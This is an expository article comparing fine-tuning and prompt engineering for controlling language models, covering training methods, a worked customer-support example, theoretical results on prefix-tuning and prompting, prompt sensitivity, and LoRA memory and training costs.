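# Fine-tuning and prompt engineering as ways to control language models: cost, transfer and sensitivity to wording

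## Two ways to change what a language model does

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and other developers use them to build products such as search tools and coding assistants. These developers can change a model's behavior in two main ways. Fine-tuning (some papers call it parameter-tuning) means training the model further, which changes some or all of its weights, the numbers the network computes with. Prompt engineering means choosing the model's input text to get the behavior the developer wants, without changing the weights.

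Some researchers criticize both fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They usually object that fine-tuning is expensive and does not carry over to other models and tasks, and that prompts fail when their wording changes slightly and are hard to make robust or to interpret. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly these criticisms.

One line of notation covers both methods. Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x be the text that goes in, y the text that comes out and θ (theta) the weights. The model is then a probability p(y | x; θ), the chance of output y given input x and weights θ. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write in this way (with a slightly different symbol for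 the model):

p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

Fine-tuning replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, while prompt engineering keeps θ and changes the prompt x. Every factor in the product depends on x, so changing one word of the prompt can shift all of them. If the first token of the answer changes as a result, the remaining factors shift again. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes prompt engineering as a search among the behaviours that a fixed model can already produce, and fine-tuning as a change to that set.

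### Training, which changes θ

Pretraining starts from random weights θ. The maker runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. Meta pretrained Llama 3, the example Zeng and colleagues use, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Later stages of training start from the resulting weights. A fine-tune's base model is the model it starts from, whether or not that model has already been trained to follow instructions.

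Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, usually from a human expert. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average of −log p(y | x; θ) over those pairs. An answer with a probability of 1/2 under the model adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6, so the least likely answers contribute most to the average.

Preference training needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a person's judgment of which answer in each pair is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. Under the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The language model then writes new answers,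 the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a reward model and limits how far the trained model moves from a fixed reference model.

Reinforcement learning also works with a grader that doesn't rely on human preferences, such as a program that checks a sum. In one widely used method, summarised in *WildTrace* (2026), the model writes several answers to each question, and training rates each answer by its reward relative to the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rules that checked the accuracy and format of answers. Türkoğlu reports that the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. For tasks without an answer key, the grader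 is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

A developer can fine-tune a model without changing all its weights. A LoRA adapter, for example, is a pair of small trained matrices whose product the developer adds to a frozen weight matrix.

### Prompts, which change x

Most products begin with a system prompt, standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that even a single sentence makes a difference, and gives an example that assigns the model the role of a coding assistant specialising in Python.

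Few-shot examples are questions with their answers, placed in the prompt before the question that the model has to answer. OpenAI researchers typically put 10 to 100 examples in each few-shot prompt when they tested GPT-3 in 2020. According to Türkoğlu, the examples raised accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. The researchers left open whether the examples taught the model a task or helped it recognise one from pretraining.

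A soft prompt falls between prompt engineering and fine-tuning. A language model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A soft prompt consists of trained vectors that the developer places before the input in place of words. In the notation above, it changes x and leaves the weights θ frozen, but the developer finds it by the same gradient-based optimisation that fine-tuning uses. *From Instruction to Output* (2026) treats the technique as a remedy for brittle prompts. Dingler classifies it as training because making a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals and the result is unreadable.

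### One assistant, built both ways

Suppose an online lamp shop wants a support assistant that is brief, warm and never promises refunds. The last requirement has a real precedent: in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. With prompt engineering, the shop might write this system prompt:

> You are the support assistant of an online lamp shop. Keep your answers brief. Be warm. Never promise a refund; tell customers that a colleague decides on refunds.

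The prompt is clear enough for a new employee but leaves a lot open. "Brief" could mean fifteen words or eighty. "You should be fine, most people get their money back" may or may not count as a promise. The prompt also doesn't cover vouchers or exchanges, or specify which instruction takes priority when an upset customer needs more than a brief answer.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say*. The prompt omits essential requirements, so several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement anyway, with accuracy above 98%. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in some situations. A refund rule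 looks more like a conditional requirement, so the shop would be unwise to leave it out.

To fine-tune for the same goal, the shop writes examples of good answers. Three of them might look like this.

| Customer's message | Answer to train on | What the example leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| The shade arrived cracked. I want my money back. | I'm so sorry about that! A colleague decides on refunds and will write to you today. | Whether to hand over every complaint, or only requests for money |
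| Which bulb fits the Oslo desk lamp? | An E14, up to 40 watts. Enjoy the light! | Whether answers should stay this short when the question is harder; anything at all about refunds |
| Your site says I can get a refund within 30 days. Is that right? | Good question! A colleague who handles refunds will confirm that for you. | Whether the assistant may repeat the shop's published policy |

The examples specify what the prompt left vague. "Brief" now means fewer than twenty words, and "warm" means an exclamation mark and some sympathy. But the examples only illustrate the prohibition that the prompt stated with the word "never". Other patterns fit the same three answers equally well, such as avoiding the subject of policy or passing on any message that mentions money. More examples would rule out some of these. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's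 public document on how its models should behave, lists this problem among the reasons why models depart from that document. A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Examples can also teach a model things nobody intended. The reply about the cracked shade says that a colleague will write today, and a model trained on many such replies may promise a same-day answer even on a Sunday. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* similarly warns of a model that offers to schedule a meeting when it cannot. The proportions of the examples matter too. If 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% should be in real use, the model will refuse too often, according to the guide. Two of the shop's three answers refer the customer to a colleague, which is probably far too many.

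The same three pairs could go into the system prompt instead. They would then be few-shot examples, and θ would stay as it was.

### Prompts and fine-tunes as layers

The model that the shop prompts has itself been fine-tuned. Its maker has usually trained it with supervised fine-tuning and preference training or reinforcement learning, and prompts rely on that training. When Wang and colleagues compared methods on Google's Gemma 2, the version with only pretraining often failed to follow instructions, so they limited their detailed analysis of prompting to the instruction-tuned version.

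OpenAI aims to train its models to follow a few hard rules that no developer or user can override, a larger set of defaults that they can override, and a chain of command that determines which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. A system prompt can adjust the defaults, which still apply to anything the prompt doesn't cover. For this reason, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's success with unstated requirements depends on how its maker trained it. The defaults can also change when the maker updates the model.

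Fine-tuning also depends on prompting, because a fine-tuned model still needs a prompt. OpenAI advises developers to find the instructions that work best before fine-tuning and to put them in every training example. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt during training has large effects across tasks. The prompt used after training can matter too. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.710 out of a possible 1 on a classification task with the default prompt, and between 0.554 and 0.650 with four others. Those four prompts added worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they changed more than the wording. Other fine-tuned models in the same study did about as well or slightly better with new prompts.

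### The complaint as six claims

Wang and colleagues have a stake in criticizing fine-tuning and prompting, because they propose a third method, steering, which alters the network's internal activations while it runs. They support their criticism of fine-tuning with a single 2024 paper, by Hase and colleagues, on problems with model editing. Their main comparison tests steering against prompts but does not test fine-tuning as an alternative way to reach the same goal. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which calls the effects of prompts indirect and highly sensitive to context, also argues for steering. The complaint about the two methods may still be right, but it combines claims that need different kinds of evidence.

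- Fine-tuning costs too much. Only accounts of computing, data, labour and running costs can settle this, and the answer depends on what goes into the account. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation of GPT-3's pretraining and the reinforcement learning stage under 2%, on figures that Türkoğlu gives, but those figures omit the human labelling. Prompts have costs too: Wang and colleagues themselves call prompt design labour-intensive.

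- A fine-tune does not transfer to other models. Transfer means that a fine-tune or prompt made for one model or task still works on another, and the direct test is to move it and measure again. Prompts face the same charge. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) argues that developers must repeat their prompt work whenever the model changes. Suppliers' timetables bear on how often that happens. OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, and it shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models.

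- Fine-tuning on one task does not help with others. The opposite problem deserves equal attention. Spillover is a change in behaviour outside the task or condition that the training covered, and for the lamp shop it might mean an assistant that has become curt in its product descriptions. Finding it takes training experiments that test the model before and after on tasks absent from the training data.

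- Prompts are too sensitive to wording. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output or score when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Researchers measure it by making meaning-preserving changes, such as a typo, a new separator or a paraphrase, that leave the correct answer the same. A brittleness score then gives the share of variation in correctness that comes from wording and not from the difficulty of the items. Only a test of both methods under the same rewordings can show whether fine-tuning cures the problem.

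- Prompts give only coarse control. The tests here ask for a quality by degrees, or for many things at once, or for things that conflict. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, prompted three 2026 models to chat in a style anywhere from "very masculine" to "very feminine", in seven steps, and had 1,060 people rate the conversations. Average ratings moved in the right direction, but at the extremes they stayed nearer the middle than the prompts asked for. Human raters are expensive, so many studies of qualities like warmth use an LLM judge, whose verdicts can themselves depend on how its prompt is worded.

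- Prompts are hard to interpret. This is an odd charge to bring against prompts alone, since anyone can read a system prompt, while the difference between θ and θ′ may run to billions of numbers. Wang and colleagues mean that the mechanism by which a prompt takes effect remains unclear. Evidence on that has to come from inspecting the network's internal activity, or the weight change itself in the case of a fine-tune. A high score on a task does not explain how either method produced it.

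## Theory: what a prompt can make a fixed model do

With θ fixed, a prompt can only work through computations that the network already performs. Several groups of theorists have tried to prove how much this restricts a developer. Most of their results concern the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They focus especially on its attention layers, where each token's vector takes in information from the others.

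An attention layer contains one or more heads. For each position i, a head scores every position j that it can see, using the vectors at both positions and two trained matrices, W_Q and W_K. It exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives A_ij, the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The head then multiplies each vector x_j by a third trained matrix, W_V, and adds up the results in those shares:

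t_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

### A prefix in one attention layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how t_i changes when a developer places an extra vector s in front of the input. They studied prefix-tuning, which trains such vectors separately for every layer. Any prompt in words has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to prompts.

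Write e_ij for the exponentiated score between positions i and j. Without the prefix, A_ij is e_ij divided by the sum of all the e_ir. The prefix adds one term, e_is, to that sum and leaves e_ij as it was. Let α_i be the share of attention that the prefix takes:

α_i = e_is / (e_is + Σ_r e_ir)

Each of the other tokens now gets (1 − α_i)·A_ij, and the head's output becomes

α_i · W_V · s + (1 − α_i) · t_i

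Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. Adding a prefix with a score of 10 takes half of the attention and leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much as the second, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio. Fine-tuning can change it by altering W_Q and W_K, which could turn the scores into 1, 3 and 6.

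The prefix therefore adds a bias to the output. The size of the bias depends on the token at position i, but its direction, W_V·s, is the same for every input. A prefix of ten vectors can mix ten directions, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues inspected, the mixture hardly varied between inputs.

The derivation assumes that the vectors entering the layer are the same with and without the prefix, which is true only in the first layer. In later layers, the bias added earlier has already changed those vectors, so the attention pattern can change too. Petrov and colleagues extended the analysis to a second layer, leaving out the feed-forward step in between. Each new term in the attention scores depended on a single token, whereas fine-tuning could also change how the scores depend on pairs of tokens. The proof also covers only text that comes before the input. It doesn't extend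 to instructions placed after a customer's message, because their vectors take in information from that message.

### What small models could learn from a prefix

The same researchers trained very small transformers on lists of digits to see which tasks a prefix could teach them. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort lists in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

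Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. Trained prefixes raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy at sorting a list and then adding one to each digit, a combination the model had never seen. But prefix tuning reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

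In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few trained parameters.

These results suggest that prompts select and combine skills that a model already has. This would rarely limit the lamp shop, whose model has seen many short, friendly replies. This account also implies that if a prompt can get a harmful answer out of a model after safety training, the training only masked the skill without removing it.

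*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes prefix-tuning's poor performance to the balance between the two terms in the formula rather than to the fixed attention pattern. When the prefix is long compared with the input, α_i is large and shrinks the model's original output t_i, while a long input makes α_i small and leaves the prefix with little effect. This explanation is consistent with the algebra, and it would predict poor performance even on tasks that need no new attention pattern.

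*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit from probability theory. It treats a network trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each possible task and revises these probabilities as it reads. A prompt is evidence that can make a likely task certain, but Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero. The paper concludes that overcoming some of these limits requires changing the weights.

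### Proofs that some models can do anything when prompted

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function of a unit vector to any desired accuracy, given the right prefix. This result seems at first to contradict their earlier work.

The two results are compatible because an input of one vector has no other input tokens, so relative attention among input tokens doesn't matter. Each prefix vector marks a location and stores the output wanted there. The head attends most to the prefix vectors closest to the input and returns an average of their stored outputs. To handle sequences of T tokens, the researchers stacked T + 2 attention layers and set the fixed weights by hand.

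The prefix may have to be very long. Their bound on its length grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m, which must be at least 8, is the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie. At m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or roughly 10¹¹⁴. The number of parameters in a network trained for the purpose typically grows as ε^−m, so halving the error at m = 8 multiplies it by 256. A better proof might reduce the factor for prefixes, and the researchers leave open whether prompting is inherently so inefficient.

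*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that prompting is also Turing-complete. The paper constructs one transformer of finite size that, given the right prompt, can compute any computable function on inputs of any length. The prompt is a program for a simple abstract machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The program's instructions can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit in the current cell, or halt. The transformer's weights act as an interpreter for this program. The model records each step in its output and computes the state of the tapes from that record.

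The proof assumes exact arithmetic and "hardmax" attention, in which all the attention goes to the position with the highest score. It also needs the written steps, because without them a transformer cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

Both theorems show that there is a model such that, for every function, some prompt works. They don't establish what prompts can do with the particular model a developer has. For example, if one layer of a transformer multiplies everything by zero, the information in the prompt is lost and no prompt can help. Petrov and colleagues say that their models are "constructed rather than trained" and that ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such weights.

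Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, weaken this objection. They proved that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, so the weights need not be special. The prompt determines which function the network approximates. They compute a soft prompt for each function by solving a system of linear equations, and the network uses it much as the 2024 construction does, averaging stored values by closeness. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, also proved universality for a one-layer model, and they proved an exponential lower bound on the number of soft-prompt tokens it needs to memorise any dataset.

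A prompt made of real words is more limited in what it can make a model do. A vocabulary of three tokens allows only three one-token prompts, but there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. Allowing longer prompts increases the number of possible prompts, but this helps only up to a point. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers within a fixed error if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. As the prompt gets longer, the model's outputs for certain pairs of questions become more alike.

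Yu and colleagues reconcile this with Turing completeness by noting that Qiu and colleagues used a specially constructed transformer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' theorem covers every transformer of the standard type. The assumptions about attention probably matter more. Standard attention gives some weight to every token in a long prompt, which leaves less for the question, whereas hardmax attention can put all its weight on one token. Qiu and colleagues' model can also write as many intermediate steps as it needs before the answer.

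### A context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues (2025) showed, with algebra short enough to check by hand, that the effect of a context can be written as a change to the model's weights. This makes prompting look like a form of fine-tuning.

After attention, a transformer passes each vector to a small feed-forward network, which starts by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a(x) be the attention output at the last token of input x alone, and a(C,x) the output when a context C comes first. The aim is to find a change ΔW that lets the network do without the context and still compute the same thing:

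(W + ΔW) · a(x) = W · a(C,x)

One solution is

ΔW = W · (a(C,x) − a(x)) · a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

To check it, multiply by a(x). The product a(x)ᵀ·a(x) equals ‖a(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W·(a(C,x) − a(x)), exactly the difference that the context made.

If a matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the context is a single prefix vector s with W_V·s = (0, 4), then the formula from the start of this section gives a(C,x) as a mixture of (0, 4) and a(x).

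| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a(x), without the context | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Share of attention taken by the context | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a(C,x), with the context | (1, 2) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| W·a(x) | (2, 0) | (4, 4) |
| W·a(C,x) | (3, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Rows of ΔW | (0.5, 0) and (2, 0) | (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) |

The context is the same in both columns, but the weight changes differ. If the developer applied the first change to both inputs, the result for input 2 would be (5, 8) instead of the prompted model's (4, 5).

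A fine-tune must apply the same change to every input. The matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −1.5) gives the right result for both of these inputs, but it fails for a third input with a(x) = (0, 2). If the context again takes half of the attention, it shifts the result by (1, 2), while the matrix shifts it by (−1, −3). In general, a fine-tune can only approximate what a prompt does across many inputs.

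The equation holds for any context, including nonsense, so it is not evidence that a model has learned something from its prompt. ΔW is not unique, because adding any matrix that maps a(x) to zero gives another solution. Each ΔW applies to only one position in one layer, and the model needs a new one for each token it writes. In most transformers, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network through a direct connection, and matching that part of the effect requires an extra correction.

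### Why a small rewording might change the answer

None of the results so far explains why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two wordings produce at some layer, and let Δh be the difference between them. Let g be the gradient, which describes how fast the log probability of the correct next token changes as h₀ moves in each direction. To a first approximation,

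Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right-hand side can't be larger than ‖g‖·‖Δh‖. If that product is close to zero, the two wordings must give almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models of up to four billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly pulled pictures of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart.

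That contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. They did not scale the language models' vectors in the same way, since one distance is 70. Part of the growth may therefore come from longer vectors in later layers.

A high upper bound also permits a large difference in probability without causing one. If g is (0.1, 0) and Δh is (0, 70), the bound is 7, but the estimated difference is zero because the two vectors are at right angles. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small steps, but the argument depends on large ones. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

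They found that within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, though each family contained only two or three models. They also intervened directly, by copying the internal state from one wording into the model's run on the other. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49, about a twelvefold difference in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the gap to 1.66. Copying it at the halfway point reduced the gap to 1.06, and at three quarters to 0.73.

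This confirms that the difference in wording reaches the output through these internal states, as expected, since the output is computed from them. Copying the states at a later layer also leaves fewer layers in which the runs can diverge again. The experiment does not show that the models would be less sensitive if they clustered equivalent prompts.

Some of the measured sensitivity may also come from where the answer letter appears in the model's reply. Some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. A model that replies "The correct answer is B" to one and "B" to the other has given the same answer, but the probability of "B" as the next token after the prompt will differ greatly.

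The comparison of different edits is more useful to prompt writers. Typos usually changed the model's internal state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest this is because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The rewording experiments cover how much such edits change scores.

### From proofs to deployed models

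Finding a good prompt can be hard even when one is proven to exist. Yu and colleagues showed that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can reach a given error on a task is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. This result concerns the worst case, and a developer who just wants shorter answers may still find a good prompt in a minute.

Their results on length are similarly hard to apply. The prompt makes almost no difference to the average error per token when the answer is long enough compared with the prompt. When the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same reply to every question with the same length and last token. They advise keeping prompt length roughly proportional to answer length. But the thresholds depend on the model, and the theorems don't give them for any real one, so the lamp shop can't use these results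 to decide whether two pages of instructions are too many.

Yu and colleagues also prove how many test questions a developer needs before a prompt's score can be trusted on new ones. The lamp shop's system prompt has about 35 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula gives about 317,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the score is within 10 percentage points of the true rate. The number is high because the guarantee covers every prompt of that length, including one that a search program picked because it happened to suit the test questions. For a single prompt written before anyone looked at the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives 185. This difference is a good reason to test an optimised prompt on questions that the optimiser never saw.

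Developers most need to know which behaviours prompts can produce in a given trained model. Petrov and colleagues describe this question as open and considerably harder than the one they answered. Bhargava and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to approach it by experiment in *What's the Magic Word?*. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, where it means all the states into which an operator can steer a system. For a language model, it means all the outputs that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce. According to Yu and colleagues, the study examined whether such short prompts could push a model's output distribution closer to a target. Even a complete map of the reachable set would not tell a shop whether a prompt that produces the right reply to one customer will also work for the next.

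The prefix derivation also describes a single pass through the network, while many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A prompt that changes the first line of that reasoning changes what all the later tokens attend to. The small sorting models did not write out any reasoning, so their failures may overstate the limits of prompting in models that do.

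## Cost accounts: what fine-tuning and prompting each cost

When no prompt gets the behaviour a developer wants, the remaining option is to train the model, and the first obstacle is memory. Just running a model requires holding its weights in memory, and 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each take up 140 GB. Training needs far more memory, mainly because of how it updates each weight.

Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient of the loss for one weight w, then with common settings, and leaving out two small corrections, each step computes

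m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

The learning rate η sets the step size. The average m smooths out noise in the gradient, and dividing by √v keeps the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. Each average takes 4 bytes per weight. Each weight is stored in memory twice, as a 2-byte copy for fast calculation and a 4-byte copy for updates. The 4-byte copy is necessary because rounding would erase small updates to the 2-byte copy. In a common 2-byte format, 1 plus 0.0001 rounds to 1.

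*ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down as follows.

| What training keeps in memory | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2-byte copy | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weights, 4-byte copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

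That would fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs, not counting activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for each token until it computes the gradients. *ZeRO* gives a smaller example from practice. The 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 take only 3 GB, but the model would not train on a 32 GB GPU. At 16 bytes per weight it needs 24 GB, and activations and working space need more than the remaining 8 GB. Developers can split the 16 bytes across several GPUs, as *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes, but the total stays the same.

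### How LoRA reduces the memory

Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA adapters in *LoRA* (2021), write the change to a frozen weight matrix W as

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together, A and B hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the developer can add it to W.

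A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model. For an input vector x, A reduces x to 16 numbers, B expands those into 8,192, and the model adds the result, times a constant, to Wx. Training updates only A and B. Afterwards the developer can permanently add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as the base model.

ΔW can move the layer's output in only 16 directions, the columns of B. How far it moves in each direction depends on the input.

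If every matrix in a 70-billion-weight model had this shape, the adapters would contain about 273 million numbers and need 4.4 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need no gradients or averages, so they stay at 140 GB. The total is about 144 GB, instead of 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report a smaller saving for GPT-3, where they trained 10,000 times fewer numbers and used a third of the GPU memory. The ratio depends partly on how many bytes per weight the full fine-tune uses. In either case, shrinking the adapter further would save almost no memory, because the frozen weights take up nearly all of it.

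QLoRA, a LoRA variant from 2023, reduced the memory needed for the frozen weights by storing each in 4 bits, or half a byte, so 70 billion weights take about 35 GB. It trains an ordinary adapter on top. Methods like this made fine-tuning possible for hobbyists. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), one person can now fine-tune a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a single consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of that model would need 112 GB at 16 bytes per weight.

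### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

The saving is only useful if the adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, a company that sells LoRA training, carefully tests this. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, using full fine-tuning and adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have put one method at a disadvantage.

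They measured log loss, the average of −log p that supervised fine-tuning minimises. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

The researchers explain this by capacity. They cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and they estimate that memorising a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. Suppose the lamp shop has 3,000 example conversations of 300 tokens each. Those 900,000 tokens would take at most about 900,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million numbers, enough to store 6 million bits. The estimate is rough, but the shop seems unlikely to run out of room. A company that continues pretraining on billions of tokens might run out. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA on about 20 billion tokens in *LoRA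 Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Thinking Machines reports general agreement that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning in such settings, though it forgets less.

The choice of layers mattered more than the number of trained parameters. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapters on the attention matrices only, and many later papers followed them. In the 2025 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each update used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may seldom matter in practice.

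In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched full fine-tuning. Each answer earns a single reward, which carries about 1 bit of information however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, well within that adapter's capacity. The researchers predict that LoRA could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million answers.

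LoRA saves computation as well as memory, though less of it. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning does three operations per token, each taking N² multiplications:

1. multiply the input by W to get the output;
2. pass the gradient back through W to the layer before;
3. compute the gradient for W itself.

LoRA still does the first two. It replaces the third with work on A and B that takes 6NR multiplications, where R is the rank. With N = 8,192 and R = 16, the total is 135.0 million multiplications, 67% of the 201.3 million needed without LoRA. The calculation leaves out the attention scores, which take a growing share of the computation as inputs get longer.

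These results measure loss, which may not closely track performance on a task. *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), by Baseten, which sells services for running models, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to write clinical notes and found that small differences in loss could go with significant differences in performance on the task. Developers still have to test an adapter on the task itself to know whether it is good enough.

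### What a training run costs

A developer who rents training by the token doesn't have to buy the memory. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the company's prices for training LoRA adapters on models from several makers. The last column below applies those prices to the lamp shop's 900,000 tokens, with three passes over the data.

| Base model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | The shop's run |
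|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.737 | $1.99 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 | $17.82 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $86.40 |

The larger models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The company sets its prices by the number of weights used, so the 117-billion-weight model costs less than twice as much to train as the 8-billion one. Even if the shop needed ten runs to find good settings, those runs would cost $864 on the most expensive model in the table.

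Fine-tuning therefore no longer takes too much computing for a small developer, but LoRA does not reduce other costs, such as the labor of preparing training data. If a member of staff needs five minutes to write or correct each of the 3,000 conversations, the work takes 250 hours and costs $7,500 at an illustrative $30 an hour. The shop might get by with fewer examples or let another model draft them, but someone would still have to check the drafts.

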